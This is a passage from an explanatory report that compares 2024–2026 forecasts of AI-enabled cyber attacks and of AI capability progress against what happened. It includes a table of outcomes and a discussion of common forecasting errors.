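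One of the NCSC's forecasts may already be coming true ahead of time. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency judged in June 2026 that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Five months later it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses, although it did not say how many involved old technology.

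### Google DeepMind and the Five Eyes

In April 2025 Google DeepMind judged that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough abilities. No later evidence contradicts this for those models. But Mythos Preview appeared only a year later, so anyone still applying the finding to new models in 2026 would have been badly misled.

The Five Eyes agencies warned on 22 June 2026 that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They also warned that AI could transform attack and defence within "months rather than years", in Martin's words. In September, Martin found no rise in attacks to match the record patching, and the warning looked exaggerated. By late November the increase in risk was visible, but standard security practice would have stopped most of the attacks,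 so they did not yet amount to a transformation. No outcome could prove the second warning wrong, because the agencies said only that a transformation could happen.

By early December 2026, the record looked like this:

| Forecast | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certainly | Borne out in direction, but nobody has measured the size |
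| NCSC, January 2024: more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out |
| NCSC, January 2024: malware and exploits keep relying on human expertise in the near term | No probability given | Too slow |
| Google DeepMind, April 2025: models of the time enable breakthroughs | Unlikely | Borne out, but soon out of date |
| NCSC, May 2025: AI hacking tools spread to more attackers | Highly likely | Borne out |
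| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Too slow on capability, not yet testable for real attacks |
| NCSC, May 2025: critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Not yet testable |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: AI increases cyber risk in the coming months | Likely | Borne out |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: AI transforms attack and defence within months | Could | Not yet testable |
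| NCSC, November 2026: ransomware attack on critical infrastructure with AI-powered malware by 2028 | Highly likely | Not yet testable |
| NCSC, November 2026: states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Not yet testable |

None of these forecasts has turned out to overstate the threat, but the table is biased against showing overstatements, because a forecast that something will happen by 2028 can come true early but can't fail until 2028 is over.

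### Underestimating capability and underestimating harm

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

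Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

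Todd identifies two causes of his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Such scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that still fails nearly every task may be improving quickly.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge. A separate survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, had more mixed results. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest failure was on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

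People who underestimate AI's capabilities do not necessarily underestimate its harms. Todd notes that most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. In the Massachusetts laboratory trial, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed. In computer security, the marked rise in attacks came months after models had the relevant skills. Harm also depends on what attackers and defenders do, which a forecaster can misjudge even when right about the models.

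When a capability arrives earlier or later than expected, planners should correct its date without automatically changing their estimate of the damage. Suppose a planner expected a model to gain some ability in January 2028 and criminals to use it a year later, but the model gains it in January 2027. The expected date of criminal use should also move earlier, but the planner needs separate evidence on whether criminals will still take a year. They might take less time because better models also make it easier to build the necessary tools, or more time because defenders have started preparing.

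### Recurring errors

People often mistake a demonstrated capability for one that attackers are already using. Those who suspected that Mythos Preview had produced the criminal exploit Google found may have made this mistake. Defenders can make the same mistake about their own progress. The 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners found show what AI can find, but nobody is safer until someone fixes the flaws and users install the fixes.

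Another mistake is to take a quiet period as proof of safety. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. But a few quiet weeks were very weak evidence, because attackers take time to adopt a new model and reports arrive late. The quiet of late September was better evidence, because three months had passed since the Five Eyes warning. Even so, a planner who cancelled repairs because of it would have regretted it by the end of November.

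The third is failing to update. The NCSC's second assessment came out 15 months after its first, and its third 18 months after that. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 14-fold in 18 months. The NCSC issued other warnings in between, but a company that relied on the May 2025 assessment could have still believed fully automated attacks were unlikely while AISI was watching models complete them on practice networks. Frequent checking also helps forecasters find their own mistakes. Todd says he had corrected both of his by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.
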